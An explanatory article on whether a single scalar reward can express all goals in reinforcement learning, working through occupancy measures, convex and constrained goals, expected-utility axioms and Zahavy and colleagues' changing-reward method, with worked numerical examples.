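# Do changing rewards show that scalar reward is enough?

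## What does it mean to say that scalar reward is enough?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. Each time it acts, its surroundings change and it receives a number, the reward. With practice, it learns to act in ways that bring more reward. Designers use the reward to set the agent's task. For example, a robot that should collect empty cans gets a point for each can, and if it should also move smoothly, it loses a fraction of a point for each jerk. This reward is scalar because it is a single number at each step, however many things the designer cares about. A vector reward is instead a list with one number for each of those things.

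Many researchers hold that scalar reward is enough, but they differ over what it is enough for. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) shows that no single fixed reward can express certain goals, such as keeping behavior as varied as possible. It also shows that an agent that only maximizes reward can reach such goals if a second algorithm keeps changing the reward in response to what the agent has done. Whether this result supports the general claim that scalar reward is enough depends on what that claim means, which a little mathematics helps to make precise.

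### States, policies and returns

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on earlier history. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The simplest policies, called stationary policies, give each action a probability that depends only on the current state. Other policies can depend on the whole history.

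A reward function assigns a number r(s, a) to each state s and action a. The reward is fixed (in the papers, a stationary Markov reward) if that number doesn't depend on the time or on what the agent did before. A changing reward is a reward function that the designer or another algorithm replaces from round to round.

The agent tries to maximize its return, which is its expected total reward, meaning the total averaged over chance outcomes. Over an endless run this total can grow without limit, so the return is usually defined in one of two other ways. The discounted return multiplies the reward at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, so later rewards count for less. The average return is the reward per step over a very long run. Zahavy and colleagues multiply the discounted return by 1 − γ so that the weights on the steps add up to one, which makes both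 returns a kind of average reward per step.

Most of what follows relies on the occupancy measure of a policy, written d(s, a), which is the expected share of time the policy spends on each state-action pair. In the discounted case, earlier steps count for more, with the same weights as in the return. The shares always add up to one.

### Return is reward times occupancy

A small environment from a blog post by Szepesvári (2020), *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, illustrates how return and occupancy are related. It has two states, L and R. In L the agent can stay or move to R, and in R it can only stay. Szepesvári gives the environment two reward functions, r₀ and r₁. Under both, staying in L earns 0 and staying in R earns +1, but moving from L to R earns +1 under r₀ and −1 under r₁.

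Suppose the agent starts in L and tosses a fair coin at each step there to decide whether to stay or move to R. Let γ be 1/2, which is more instructive here than the zero Szepesvári uses for simplicity. The chance that the agent is still in L at step t, counting from zero, is (1/2)^t, and the weight on that step is 1/2 × (1/2)^t. The weighted share of time in L is therefore 1/2 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2/3. Staying in L and moving to R each account for half of that, or 1/3, and time in R accounts for the remaining 1/3.

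| State and action | Share of time d | Reward r₀ | r₀ × d | Reward r₁ | r₁ × d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, stay | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L, move to R | 1/3 | +1 | 1/3 | −1 | −1/3 |
| R, stay | 1/3 | +1 | 1/3 | +1 | 1/3 |
| Sum | 1 | | 2/3 | | 0 |

The return under r₀ should then be 2/3, which we can check directly. The expected reward is 1/2 at the first step, 3/4 at the second, 7/8 at the third and so on, and weighting these by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on gives a total of 2/3. We can find the return under r₁ without repeating these steps, because the occupancy measure is the same and only the column of rewards changes.

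The return J of a policy is J = Σ r(s, a) · d(s, a), where the sum runs over all state-action pairs and d is the occupancy measure. Zahavy and colleagues prove this for both the discounted and the average case. The expected reward at step t is the probability of each pair at that step times its reward, summed over the pairs. Adding these up over the steps gives the return. Because r(s, a) is the same at every step, it can be moved outside the sum over time, and the remaining sum is d(s, a). The argument relies on the reward being fixed. If the reward for a pair changed from one step to the next, the share of time spent on that pair would no longer determine how much reward came from it.

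The formula makes the return linear in the occupancy measure, so averaging two occupancy measures also averages their returns. For example, a policy that always stays in L has shares (1, 0, 0), in the order of the table, and a return of 0 under r₀. A policy that moves at once has shares (0, 1/2, 1/2) and a return of 1. If the agent tosses a coin once, before the run begins, to choose between these policies, the shares are (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) and the return is 1/2. Tossing the coin at every step gave a return of 2/3. The return is therefore not linear in the action probabilities, which is why researchers prefer to work with occupancy measures.

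Doing so loses nothing, because we can use an occupancy measure to construct a policy that produces it. In the example with the single coin toss, the agent spends 1/2 of its time staying in L out of 3/4 in L altogether, a ratio of 2/3. An agent that stays in L with probability 2/3 at each step, without remembering a coin toss, has the same occupancy measure. Szepesvári proves that every policy, however much of the past it uses, has the same occupancy measure as some stationary policy. Memory therefore doesn't help the agent when a goal depends only on expected shares of time.

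The choice between discounted and average return can matter a good deal. With average return, every stationary policy that ever leaves L ends up in R for good, so its return is 1 under both r₀ and r₁. The −1 for moving does not affect the long-run average.

### The reward hypothesis

A fixed reward, then, scores behavior by a weighted sum of shares of time. The reward hypothesis is the claim that every goal can be captured by some reward. It comes from Richard Sutton, a computer scientist and co-author of the field's standard textbook, and Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* dates it to 2004. Sutton claims that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" is well understood as "maximization of the expected value of the cumulative sum" of a scalar signal that the agent receives.

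Exactly what this commits a believer to was unclear for a long time. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, tried to spell it out. They treat a goal as a ranking of possible histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions, and of gambles over histories. They then ask what the ranking must be like for a reward to reproduce it. Four of their conditions come from the classical theory of expected utility, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern founded:

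- Completeness: for any two gambles, the ranking puts one above the other or counts them as equally good.
- Transitivity: the ranking contains no cycles.
- Independence: anyone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same coin toss between a banana and chocolate.
- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

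These four conditions already guarantee a number, a utility, for each history. They also guarantee a kind of reward, since the reward for each new step can be defined as the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far. Bowling and colleagues regard the hypothesis as trivially true on that reading. But such a reward can depend on everything that has happened, so computing it may take a complete memory of the past. For a reward that depends only on the latest step, they need a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference. Roughly, putting the same step in front of two histories must shrink the gap in preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step. The factor can be one, which leaves the gap unchanged. Their main theorem is that this memoryless kind of reward, with a discount that may vary from step to step, exists if and only if the ranking meets all five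 conditions.

Anyone who holds the reward hypothesis in its memoryless form must hold that every genuine goal meets all five conditions. This is a substantial commitment, especially in the case of independence and the fifth condition. Sutton's wording does not require it, since "a received scalar signal" leaves open what the signal may depend on and who computes it. A version that lets the reward depend on the whole past is much harder to refute and, for the same reason, much less informative. The hypothesis is still disputed, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists it as one of its dogmas.

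### Reward and intelligence

The phrase "reward is enough" comes from a different claim, about intelligence, which David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton made in *Reward is Enough* (2021). As quoted in *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021), their hypothesis is that intelligence and its associated abilities can be seen as a means by which an agent maximizes reward in its environment. These abilities include perception, language, social intelligence and generalization. A squirrel rewarded for survival time, for example, would need many of them to do well, so the idea is that a good enough reward maximizer in a rich enough environment would acquire them.

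The reward-is-enough hypothesis holds if maximizing some simple reward, in the right environment, requires the whole range of intelligent abilities. A goal that no reward can express would refute the reward hypothesis but not this one. Bowling and colleagues connect the two through the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. If that is what intelligence is, and if all goals are rewards to maximize, then solving reinforcement learning is sufficient for building AI. Sutton seems to accept this connection. In an interview published by AIhub, he used McCarthy's definition and accepted as "not unfair" the summary that an agent maximizing reward in a general setting will become generally intelligent.

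Silver and his colleagues write, in a passage that Vamplew and colleagues reproduce, that "a scalar reward signal can represent weighted combinations of objectives", as well as trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They are right about weighted combinations, because expected reward is linear. Give r₀ and r₁ a weight of one half each. The combined reward is 0 for both actions in L and +1 in R, and the coin-tossing policy earns 1/3 from it, which is half of 2/3 plus half of 0. The same holds for any policy and any weights. But this covers only goals that come with weights. The goal "as much r₀ as possible, while r₁ stays at or above zero" has a limit instead, and linearity does not guarantee that some choice of weights will have the same effect as that limit.

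Silver and colleagues also treat multi-objective and risk-sensitive methods as specialized. They prefer a general solution based on cumulative reward because "a solution to a specialised problem does not usually generalise". Vamplew and colleagues reply that the scalar case is the special one, because a scalar is a vector of length one.

### Stating a goal and reaching it

A year before either of the 2021 papers appeared, Szepesvári distinguished two readings of Sutton's hypothesis in a discussion of constrained MDPs, which have one reward to maximize and others that must stay above a threshold. One of his examples is a government that wants to limit the spread of a virus while keeping the economy productive. He read the hypothesis as advice that researchers should concentrate on problems with a single objective in order to make fast progress. On a narrower reading, one reward function suffices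 for whatever problem the agent is to solve. He concluded that the narrower reading fails because constrained problems are genuinely different from ordinary MDPs. He thought the advice still holds, because methods developed for a single reward are useful inside larger methods for constrained problems.

That line generalizes to two claims. The specification claim is that every goal can be stated as maximizing the expected sum of one fixed scalar reward. The method claim is that every goal can be reached using an algorithm that only maximizes scalar reward. The specification claim implies the method claim, at least in principle, because one could write down the reward and run the algorithm. The method claim does not imply the specification claim, because it allows something outside the algorithm to supply a series of different rewards. The dispute is over how much that other part can contribute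 before "reward is enough" stops being a fair description. Neither claim is about intelligence unless one adds a definition such as McCarthy's.

Zahavy and colleagues deny the specification claim but prove a limited form of the method claim, for convex goals. These goals ask the agent to minimize a convex (bowl-shaped) function f of the occupancy measure, and a fixed reward is the special case in which f is linear. They show that any algorithm that solves the ordinary reward problem can serve as a subroutine for solving the convex one. Not every goal is convex, so their theorem does not establish the method claim in general.

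The 70/30 example is about the smallest goal on which to try both claims. It has one state and two actions, and the goal is for the agent to take the first action 70% of the time. If x is the share of time spent on the first action, the function to minimize is f = (x − 0.7)².

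## Which goals can no fixed reward express, and why?

A fixed reward for the 70/30 example gives a for the first action and b for the second. A policy that takes the first action a share x of the time earns ax + b(1 − x), which is a straight line in x. If a is larger than b, the line rises, so the best policy always takes the first action, and f is 0.09. If b is larger, the best policy always takes the second action, and f is 0.49. If a and b are equal, the line is flat and every policy earns the same. No choice of a and b makes 70% the single best share.

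The same difficulty affects several goals that researchers set for real agents.

### Convex goals

A function f is convex if, between any two points, it never rises above the straight line that joins its values there. In symbols, f(αd + (1 − α)d′) ≤ αf(d) + (1 − α)f(d′) for every α between 0 and 1. In a convex goal the points d and d′ are occupancy measures. Zahavy and colleagues collect eleven instances from earlier research, of which three matter most here:

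- Maximum entropy: f(d) = Σ d(s, a) log d(s, a), which is the negative of entropy, a standard measure of how evenly something is spread. An agent that minimizes this f spreads its time as evenly as the environment allows. That is useful when it should explore before anyone has given it a task.
- Imitation of an expert: f(d) = Σ (d(s, a) − d_E(s, a))², where d_E is the expert's occupancy measure. Apart from a factor of two, the 70/30 goal is the case in which the expert takes the first action 70% of the time.
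- Constrained problems: f is minus the return under the main reward wherever the limits on the other rewards hold, and infinite everywhere else. It is convex because a blend of two occupancy measures that respect the limits respects them too.

### Why a fixed reward never calls for randomness

Zahavy and colleagues prove (Lemma 1) that, for some MDP and some convex f, no fixed reward has exactly the same optimal policies as f. This is because every fixed reward has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic, meaning it never randomizes, but some convex goals have no deterministic optimal policy.

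To see why the first fact holds, suppose an optimal policy tosses a coin between two actions in some state. The value of tossing the coin is a weighted average of the two actions' values, which can't exceed the larger of them. Always taking the better action is therefore at least as good, and the same replacement works in every other state.

The second fact comes from the entropy goal. With one state and two actions, the goal is to minimize f(x) = x log x + (1 − x) log(1 − x), where x is the probability of taking the first action. Always taking the same action gives f = 0, the highest possible value, while choosing by a fair coin flip gives the lowest, about −0.69. Every fixed reward has at least one of the two deterministic policies among its best policies, so its best policies are not the ones that minimize f.

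Geometrically, the occupancy measures an agent can achieve form a polytope, a solid with flat sides, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. A linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner, along a whole edge, on a whole side, or everywhere. In the 70/30 example the polytope is the line from 0 to 1, so a fixed reward either makes it best to always take the first action, makes it best to always take the second, or makes every mix of the two equally good.

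Giving the agent memory doesn't help either. Over a long run, an agent that uses memory to take the first action in seven of every ten steps has the same occupancy measure as one that takes it with probability 0.7 at each step, so both get the same average reward under any fixed reward function.

Lemma 1 rules out a fixed reward for some convex goals, but not all. For example, suppose the goal is to imitate a deterministic expert. In the discounted case, a reward of 1 for taking the expert's action in any state the expert visits, and 0 otherwise, makes the expert's behavior the only optimum.

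Even then, the reward may rank only the best policies correctly. Suppose there is one state with three actions, and the expert always takes the first. Under the imitation goal, where lower f is better, the policies with action shares (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/2, 0, 1/2) both give f = 0.5, while their average, (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), gives 0.375. No fixed reward can rank the three policies that way, because if it gives two policies the same return, it must give their average that return too. How much this matters depends on whether the agent reaches the optimum or stops short of it.

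### A limit that no price can enforce

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives an example of a constrained goal that no fixed reward can express. Szepesvári uses an environment with states L and R, where moving from L to R earns +1 under one reward, r₀, and −1 under another, r₁. The goal is to get the highest return under r₀ while keeping the return under r₁ at or above zero. The discount factor is zero, so only the first step counts.

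Suppose the agent starts in L with probability 0.8 and in R with probability 0.2, and let p be the probability that it stays when in L. Its return under r₀ is 0.8(1 − p) + 0.2, or 1 − 0.8p. Its return under r₁ is −0.8(1 − p) + 0.2, or 0.8p − 0.6. The limit holds when p is at least 0.75. Since staying lowers the return under r₀, the best policy within the limit stays with probability exactly 0.75. Its return is 0.4 under r₀ and 0 under r₁.

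The textbook approach to such a problem replaces the limit with a weighted term in the reward. The designer picks a weight λ, the Lagrange multiplier, and lets the agent maximize the single reward r₀ + λr₁. Staying in L then earns 0, moving earns 1 − λ, and being in R earns 1 + λ.

| Multiplier λ | Reward for moving | Best policy for the combined reward | Return under r₀ | Return under r₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
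| 0.9 | +0.1 | Always move | 1 | −0.6 |
| 1 | 0 | Any policy | 0.2 to 1 | −0.6 to 0.2 |
| 1.1 | −0.1 | Always stay | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With a multiplier below 1, the agent breaks the limit, and with one above 1, it gives up half of the return it could have had. At 1, every policy earns 0.4 from the combined reward. A policy that respects the limit has a return of at least zero under r₁, so it can earn at most 0.4 under r₀. A multiplier of 1 therefore gives the exact value of the constrained problem, but it doesn't determine which policy achieves that value, because the agent is indifferent between all of them.

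The scalarization fallacy is to assume that, because the right policy maximizes the combined reward, any policy that maximizes it is right. Szepesvári calls this argument "seriously flawed" and compares it to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who picks each move a third of the time, every strategy wins equally often on average. Only playing each move with equal probability is safe if the opponent then adapts, but the payoffs against the original opponent don't favor that strategy over any other.

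Changing the starting probabilities shows the loss of information. If the agent starts in L with probability β, where β is between 0.5 and 1, the best policy stays with probability (2β − 1)/β, which is 1/3 when β is 0.6 and 8/9 when β is 0.9. The correct multiplier is 1 in every case, so the combined reward stays the same while the best policy changes. An ordinary MDP, by contrast, always has a policy that is best from every starting state.

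### Admitting the right policy and singling it out

A reward admits the right policy if that policy maximizes the reward. It singles the policy out if no other policy does or, where several policies are right, if exactly those policies do. Admitting the right policy is too weak a standard for the specification claim, because a reward of zero for everything admits every policy for every goal, which would make the claim trivially true. A defender of the claim therefore needs more than the fact that every constrained problem of this kind has a combined reward that admits the solution.

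In larger problems, the correct multiplier does more than a reward of zero because it can rule out a lot of bad behavior, but it still leaves a tie that something else has to break. In the L and R environment, the reward does not determine how often the agent should stay, which is what the designer needs to know.

A designer could instead forbid randomization, which Szepesvári points out is hard to defend in an autonomous car, or on a website where chance decides what each customer sees. The best permitted policy in the example is then to always stay, and a multiplier of 1.1 makes it the only optimal policy. But it gets only half of the achievable return. The approach also scales badly. Szepesvári proves that even checking whether any deterministic policy respects a set of limits is NP-hard, so nobody knows an algorithm that does it efficiently for all large problems.

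### Mixtures that beat their parts

Decision theory gives a reason for these failures that doesn't involve policies or polytopes. Of the five axioms that Bowling and colleagues use, independence matters most here. Under this axiom, if A is at least as good as B, then pA + (1 − p)C must be at least as good as pB + (1 − p)C for any gamble C and probability p.

For the 70/30 goal, let A be "always take the first action" and B be "always take the second". A is better because its f is 0.09, lower than B's 0.49. Now let C be A and let p be 0.3. Mixing A with C gives back A. Mixing B with C gives the second action 30% of the time and the first 70%, so f is zero. Independence requires A to be at least as good as this mixture, but under the goal the mixture is strictly better.

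No utility function can reproduce such a ranking. The expected utility of the mixture is 0.7u(A) + 0.3u(B), and, as with rewards, this average can't be higher than both u(A) and u(B). No utility function can express the maximum-entropy goal either, because that goal ranks a fair coin flip between two constant policies above both of them.

Bowling and colleagues construct a constrained problem that also violates independence. An agent chooses twice between L and R, which are now actions. It should earn as much as possible under a main reward while keeping its expected total under a second reward at or above zero.

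| Choices | Main reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| L, L | 1 | −1 |
| L, R | 0 | −1 |
| R, L | 1 | −1 |
| R, R | 0 | 1 |

A fair coin toss between RL and RR is better than LL for certain, because the coin toss has totals of (0.5, 0), which meet the limit, while LL breaks it. Mixing each option half and half with RR gives totals of (0.25, 0.5) for the coin toss and (0.5, 0) for LL. Both mixtures meet the limit, and the one containing LL earns more, so it is now the better option. This reversal violates independence.

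Bowling and colleagues also use this environment to argue that constrained goals break continuity. They treat RR as a history that violates the limit, but RR satisfies the limit by their own figures. The argument works if LL is the violating history instead. Adding any share of LL to the coin toss between RL and RR, however small, breaks the limit, so no mixture is exactly as good as a mediocre option that stays within the limit. Dropping continuity leads to lexicographic goals, in which one reward has absolute priority over another. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops an axiomatic framework for MDPs with such goals.

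The main disagreement is over whether breaking independence is a defect in the goal or in the axiom. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) gives the usual defense of the axiom. Suppose someone has already tossed a coin to decide between C and a choice of A or B, but has hidden the result. If the coin gave C, choosing A or B makes no difference. If it did not, one should choose the better of A and B. By this reasoning, an agent with the 70/30 goal should always take the first action.

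The defense is convincing when all the value lies in how an individual run turns out. It is much less convincing when a designer wants varied data, or a strategy that an opponent can't exploit, because that value lies in the spread of behavior across runs. Bowling and colleagues disagree, at least implicitly, when they write that constrained MDPs "do not always respect our notion of" goals and purposes. Their view saves the hypothesis, but it excludes too much from what counts as a goal. Governments and engineers routinely set limits on average pollution or cost, and it would be odd to say that these are not goals.

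### Goals that depend on the past

The argument against independence relies on the expected criterion, which applies the goal function to the average over many runs. This criterion gives a perfect score to an agent that tosses a 70/30 coin once and then repeats the same action forever. Many designers would be unhappy with that agent and would prefer the realized criterion, which applies the goal function to each run and then averages the results. Under the realized criterion, the agent's average cost is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, which is worse than the 0.09 for always taking the first action.

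Under the realized criterion, the goal satisfies independence because every history has a utility, which is minus its squared distance from 70%. But the goal violates the fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. In terms of utilities, this axiom requires that u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)(u(A) − u(B)) for every step t, where t·A is A with t added at the front and γ(t) is between 0 and 1.

In a one-step run, taking the first action has a utility of −0.09 and taking the second has −0.49, so the first is better. If the agent has already taken the first action once, taking it again gives the run a utility of −0.09, while taking the second makes the share 50% and the utility −0.04, so the second is now better. For the equation to hold, γ(t) would have to be −0.125, which the axiom rules out. The value of the next action depends on what the agent has already done, and a fixed reward can't express that.

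The two criteria fail for different reasons. A reward that depends on the whole history can still represent the goal under the realized criterion, but not under the expected criterion, where no assignment of utilities to histories reproduces the goal's ranking.

Risk-sensitive goals can be impossible to express with a fixed reward for both reasons. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that should earn a high total reward but is penalized for variance. It first receives a reward of 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses an action that gives 0 or 1. If the two chance results are equally likely and the penalty is more than 2 per unit of variance, the best policy is to choose the opposite of the chance result, so that the total is always 1. This policy requires memory, and Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to a violation of the fifth axiom. The variance penalty also violates independence.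 With a penalty of exactly 2, a certain total of 1 and an even chance of 1 or 2 both score 1, but a fair coin toss between these two options scores only 0.875.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, whose work Bowling and colleagues build on, start from a more intuitive condition that they call memorylessness. It requires that which of two futures from the same state is better not depend on how the agent reached that state. Given the four classical axioms, memorylessness holds if and only if the utility has the form u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ), where τ is whatever follows step t. Each step therefore has two numbers, a reward r and a positive multiplier m on everything that comes later. A multiplier of 1/2 has the same effect as a 50% risk that the task ends there. To get the plain sum of rewards in Sutton's hypothesis, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger axiom, additivity, which fixes every multiplier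 at one.

Even a goal that satisfies all five axioms may need a second number at each step, a discount, alongside the reward. Bowling and colleagues show how a designer could still send the agent a single signal, by multiplying each reward by all the discounts that came before it. But that signal depends on the path the agent has taken, so it is not strictly a fixed reward. The departure is small, since the designer can write down both numbers in advance, but the axioms therefore support a slightly weaker claim than "one fixed scalar reward".

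*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adds a test for goals that concern the whole distribution of an agent's return. The paper proves that if such a goal satisfies the four classical axioms, it satisfies the fifth exactly when its utility function is "indifferent to γ". Roughly, this means that multiplying all returns by the discount factor γ leaves their ranking unchanged.

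### Tasks as sets and rankings of policies

So far the failures have come from randomization, limits and risk. Abel, Dabney and colleagues, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), found others that occur even among deterministic policies. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must convey it to a learning agent, Bob, through a fixed reward. The task can take one of three forms:

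- a set of acceptable policies, all of which should be optimal, while every other policy does worse;
- a partial ordering of policies, for instance some great, some good and some to avoid;
- a partial ordering of trajectories, such as "reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or else get to the subgoal in under twenty".

For each form, they prove that no fixed reward works for some tasks and environments. In one example, an agent in a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. A smaller example has two states and two actions, and the agent should take a different action in each state. If both acceptable policies are optimal, then both actions must be optimal in both states. Any policy made up of optimal actions is itself optimal, so taking the same action in both states is optimal too, even though the task doesn't allow it.

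This task is closely related to the 70/30 example. Suppose the two states alternate regardless of what the agent does. Both acceptable policies then take the first action half the time, while the two unacceptable ones take it always or never. Among deterministic policies, the task is therefore the same as the convex goal of taking the first action half the time. Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to the fifth axiom, because the right action in the second state depends on the action in the first.

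Abel and colleagues also consider a more lenient standard, under which acceptable policies need only score higher than all unacceptable ones. This helps in some cases. If the only unacceptable policy is to take the second action in both states, a designer can give the second action less reward. It doesn't help in the 70/30 example, because under any reward where 70% scores higher than 0%, 100% scores higher still.

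Another of their counterexamples is less convincing. In it, the acceptable policy and an unacceptable one differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. Both policies produce the same distribution of histories, so they have the same expected return under any reward. Bowling and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that policies with the same distribution of histories are equally good, which seems reasonable.

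Despite these failures, Alice can efficiently check whether a reward can express her task. Once the occupancy measures are known, the return is linear in the rewards, so requiring one policy to score higher than another gives a linear inequality. Abel and colleagues solve these inequalities with linear programming, which either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, extends this work with necessary and sufficient conditions for a scalar reward to realize a set of acceptable policies.

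Abel and colleagues also used the test to estimate how common the failures are. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets were inexpressible, and the expressible fraction fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. Designers don't usually want random sets of policies, so the fractions are weak evidence about practice, but they show that the failures are not confined to a few contrived cases. A task may also be expressible in each of several environments separately without any single reward expressing it in all of them, which is a problem for designers who don't know where the agent will operate.

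### Would a richer kind of reward help?

In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare 17 ways of specifying an objective, including fixed rewards, rewards with a simple memory, logical formulas and several kinds of vector reward. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, they prove whether one can express every ranking of policies that the other can, in every finite environment. They compare rankings rather than just optimal policies because training often stops short of the optimum, and a signal that also ranks mediocre policies correctly is more useful in that case.

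Convex goals are convex functions of the occupancy measure, and functions of the occupancy measure are one of the most expressive classes that Subramani and colleagues list. This class is strictly more expressive than the class of functions that score whole trajectories and average the scores. Subramani and colleagues give the example of a goal that asks for a certain trajectory to occur with probability at least 1/2 and gives no credit for going higher. No trajectory score can express this goal, because a score that favors the trajectory always makes a higher probability better, and a score that doesn't favor it gives the agent no reason to reach 1/2. If the cost is zero once the threshold is met and infinite below it, this is a constrained goal of the kind described above. The example confirms, for rankings of stationary policies, that the specification claim fails even when the reward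 can depend on the whole history.

To represent every function of the occupancy measure with vector rewards, Subramani and colleagues need one reward function for every combination of state, action and next state, which comes to 400 for ten states and four actions. They suspect that none of the most expressive formalisms in their ordering is practical to optimize in general. They also leave open whether goals that break the classical axioms are reasonable, which is the same question at issue in the disagreement over independence.

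### Who tosses the coin?

Many algorithms do make agents randomize in a controlled way, by adding an entropy bonus to the reward. In each state, the agent maximizes expected value plus H(π)/β, where H(π) is the entropy of its action probabilities and β is a positive constant. The best policy then takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the value of that action. In the 70/30 example with β = 1, a reward of 0.85 for the first action and 0 for the second leads the agent to take the first action 70% of the time.

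A fixed reward therefore singles out the right policy if the bonus is added to it. But the bonus depends on the agent's action probabilities, so it is not a reward for a state and an action, and the total is no longer linear in the occupancy measure. The reward of 0.85 also doesn't determine the policy by itself, since with β = 2 it produces 84% instead of 70%.

Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, points out that the entropy bonus violates independence in every state where the agent has a choice, and proposes a way to reconcile the bonus with independence. He separates chance, where the environment determines what happens, from choice, where the agent does. He applies independence only to chance, meaning lotteries over plans in which the agent itself never randomizes. For choice, his main condition is that the ratio between the probabilities of two actions depends only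 on the difference between their values, whatever other actions are available. A related condition relates the probability of an action to the value the agent would lose without it, and a third requires better actions to be more likely. Pitis proves that, with at least three actions, an agent satisfies these conditions if and only if it follows the exponential rule and includes the bonus when it values each state.

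He interprets the bonus as the value of being able to choose an outcome rather than having it imposed. He acknowledges that the condition on lost value is strong and that the proof relies heavily on it. His result gives a principled reason for one departure from expected reward and shows that violating independence need not be irrational when the agent is the source of the randomness.

It doesn't cover the 70/30 goal under the expected criterion, though. That goal concerns only the share of first actions, whether the randomness comes from the agent or the environment. If the environment chose the plan "always the first action" with 70% probability and "always the second" with 30%, the mixture would be better than either plan. Pure chance would then violate independence, which Pitis retains there.

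## How can a changing reward reach such a goal?

No fixed reward can make 70% the only optimal share in the 70/30 example, but a simple routine can steer an agent there. After each round, a second algorithm calculates how often the agent has taken the first action so far. It makes the next reward for that action positive if the share is below 70% and negative if it is above. The agent maximizes only its current reward.

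Zahavy and colleagues extend this routine to convex goals in general. They set the next reward to minus the gradient of f at the average occupancy measure so far. The gradient gives, for each state-action pair, how steeply f rises as the agent spends more time on that pair, so the reward is positive where more time would lower f and negative where it would raise f.

### Ten rounds of the 70/30 example

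In this example f = (x − 0.7)², where x is the share of rounds in which the agent takes the first action. The slope of f at an average share x̄ is 2(x̄ − 0.7). The next reward for the first action is the negative of that slope, 1.4 − 2x̄, and the reward for the second action is always 0. Round 1 has no history, so we set both rewards to zero and have the agent take the first action.

| Round | Reward for the first action | Action taken | Share of first actions so far | f at that share |
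|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | First | 1 | 0.09 |
| 2 | −0.6 | Second | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 3 | +0.4 | First | 0.667 | 0.0011 |
| 4 | +0.067 | First | 0.75 | 0.0025 |
| 5 | −0.1 | Second | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| 6 | +0.2 | First | 0.667 | 0.0011 |
| 7 | +0.067 | First | 0.714 | 0.0002 |
| 8 | −0.029 | Second | 0.625 | 0.0056 |
| 9 | +0.15 | First | 0.667 | 0.0011 |
| 10 | +0.067 | First | 0.7 | 0 |

Every policy in the run is deterministic, and none has an f below 0.09. Only their average meets the goal. After round 10 the rule gives a reward of zero for both actions, and under that reward every policy is optimal, whatever the goal. The sequence of rewards, rather than the final reward, steered the agent to 70%, so it is debatable whether the changing reward specifies the task.

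The share does not stay at exactly 70% if the run continues. In round 11 it moves to either 72.7% or 63.6%, and the reward becomes nonzero again. But the errors shrink as the run goes on, because the surplus, meaning the number of first actions minus 70% of the rounds, stays small. If the agent has taken the first action too often, the next round lowers the surplus by 0.7, and if it has taken it too seldom, the next round raises the surplus by 0.3. The surplus therefore never exceeds 0.7 in either direction, and after K rounds f is at most 0.49/K².

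To use the result, a designer needs a policy with the average occupancy measure. The designer can pick one of the ten policies at random and follow it for a whole run. Alternatively, the designer can follow the stationary policy with that average occupancy measure, which in this example takes the first action with probability 0.7 at each step.

### Turning the goal into a game

The rule looks natural in an example with one number to adjust. To show that it works for other convex goals, Zahavy and colleagues rewrite the goal as a game between two players.

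The rewriting uses the fact that a convex curve is the upper edge of its tangent lines. At any point, the height of the curve is the height of the highest tangent line there. The tangent line with slope λ is λx − f*(λ), where f* is the Fenchel conjugate of f:

f*(λ) = the largest value of λy − f(y) over all y.

This number is the distance by which the line λx must come down (or go up, if the number is negative) until it just touches f. For the 70/30 goal, the largest value occurs at y = 0.7 + λ/2, which gives f*(λ) = 0.7λ + λ²/4. With λ = −0.4, for instance, the tangent line is 0.24 − 0.4x. It touches f at x = 0.5, where both have a height of 0.04. Taking the highest tangent line at each point gives f back:

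f(x) = the largest value of λ(x − 0.7) − λ²/4 over all λ.

The same works for occupancy measures. There λ is a list of costs with one entry for each state-action pair, and the product λ·d is the sum of λ(s, a)d(s, a) over the pairs. The problem of minimizing f(d) becomes

min over d, max over λ, of L(d, λ) = λ·d − f*(λ).

This is a zero-sum game in which the policy player chooses d to minimize L and the cost player chooses λ to maximize it. For any given λ, f*(λ) doesn't depend on the policy, so the policy player only has to minimize λ·d. That is the same as maximizing the return under the reward −λ, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The curvature of f, which no fixed reward could reproduce, is now entirely in the f*(λ) term, which only the cost player has to account for.

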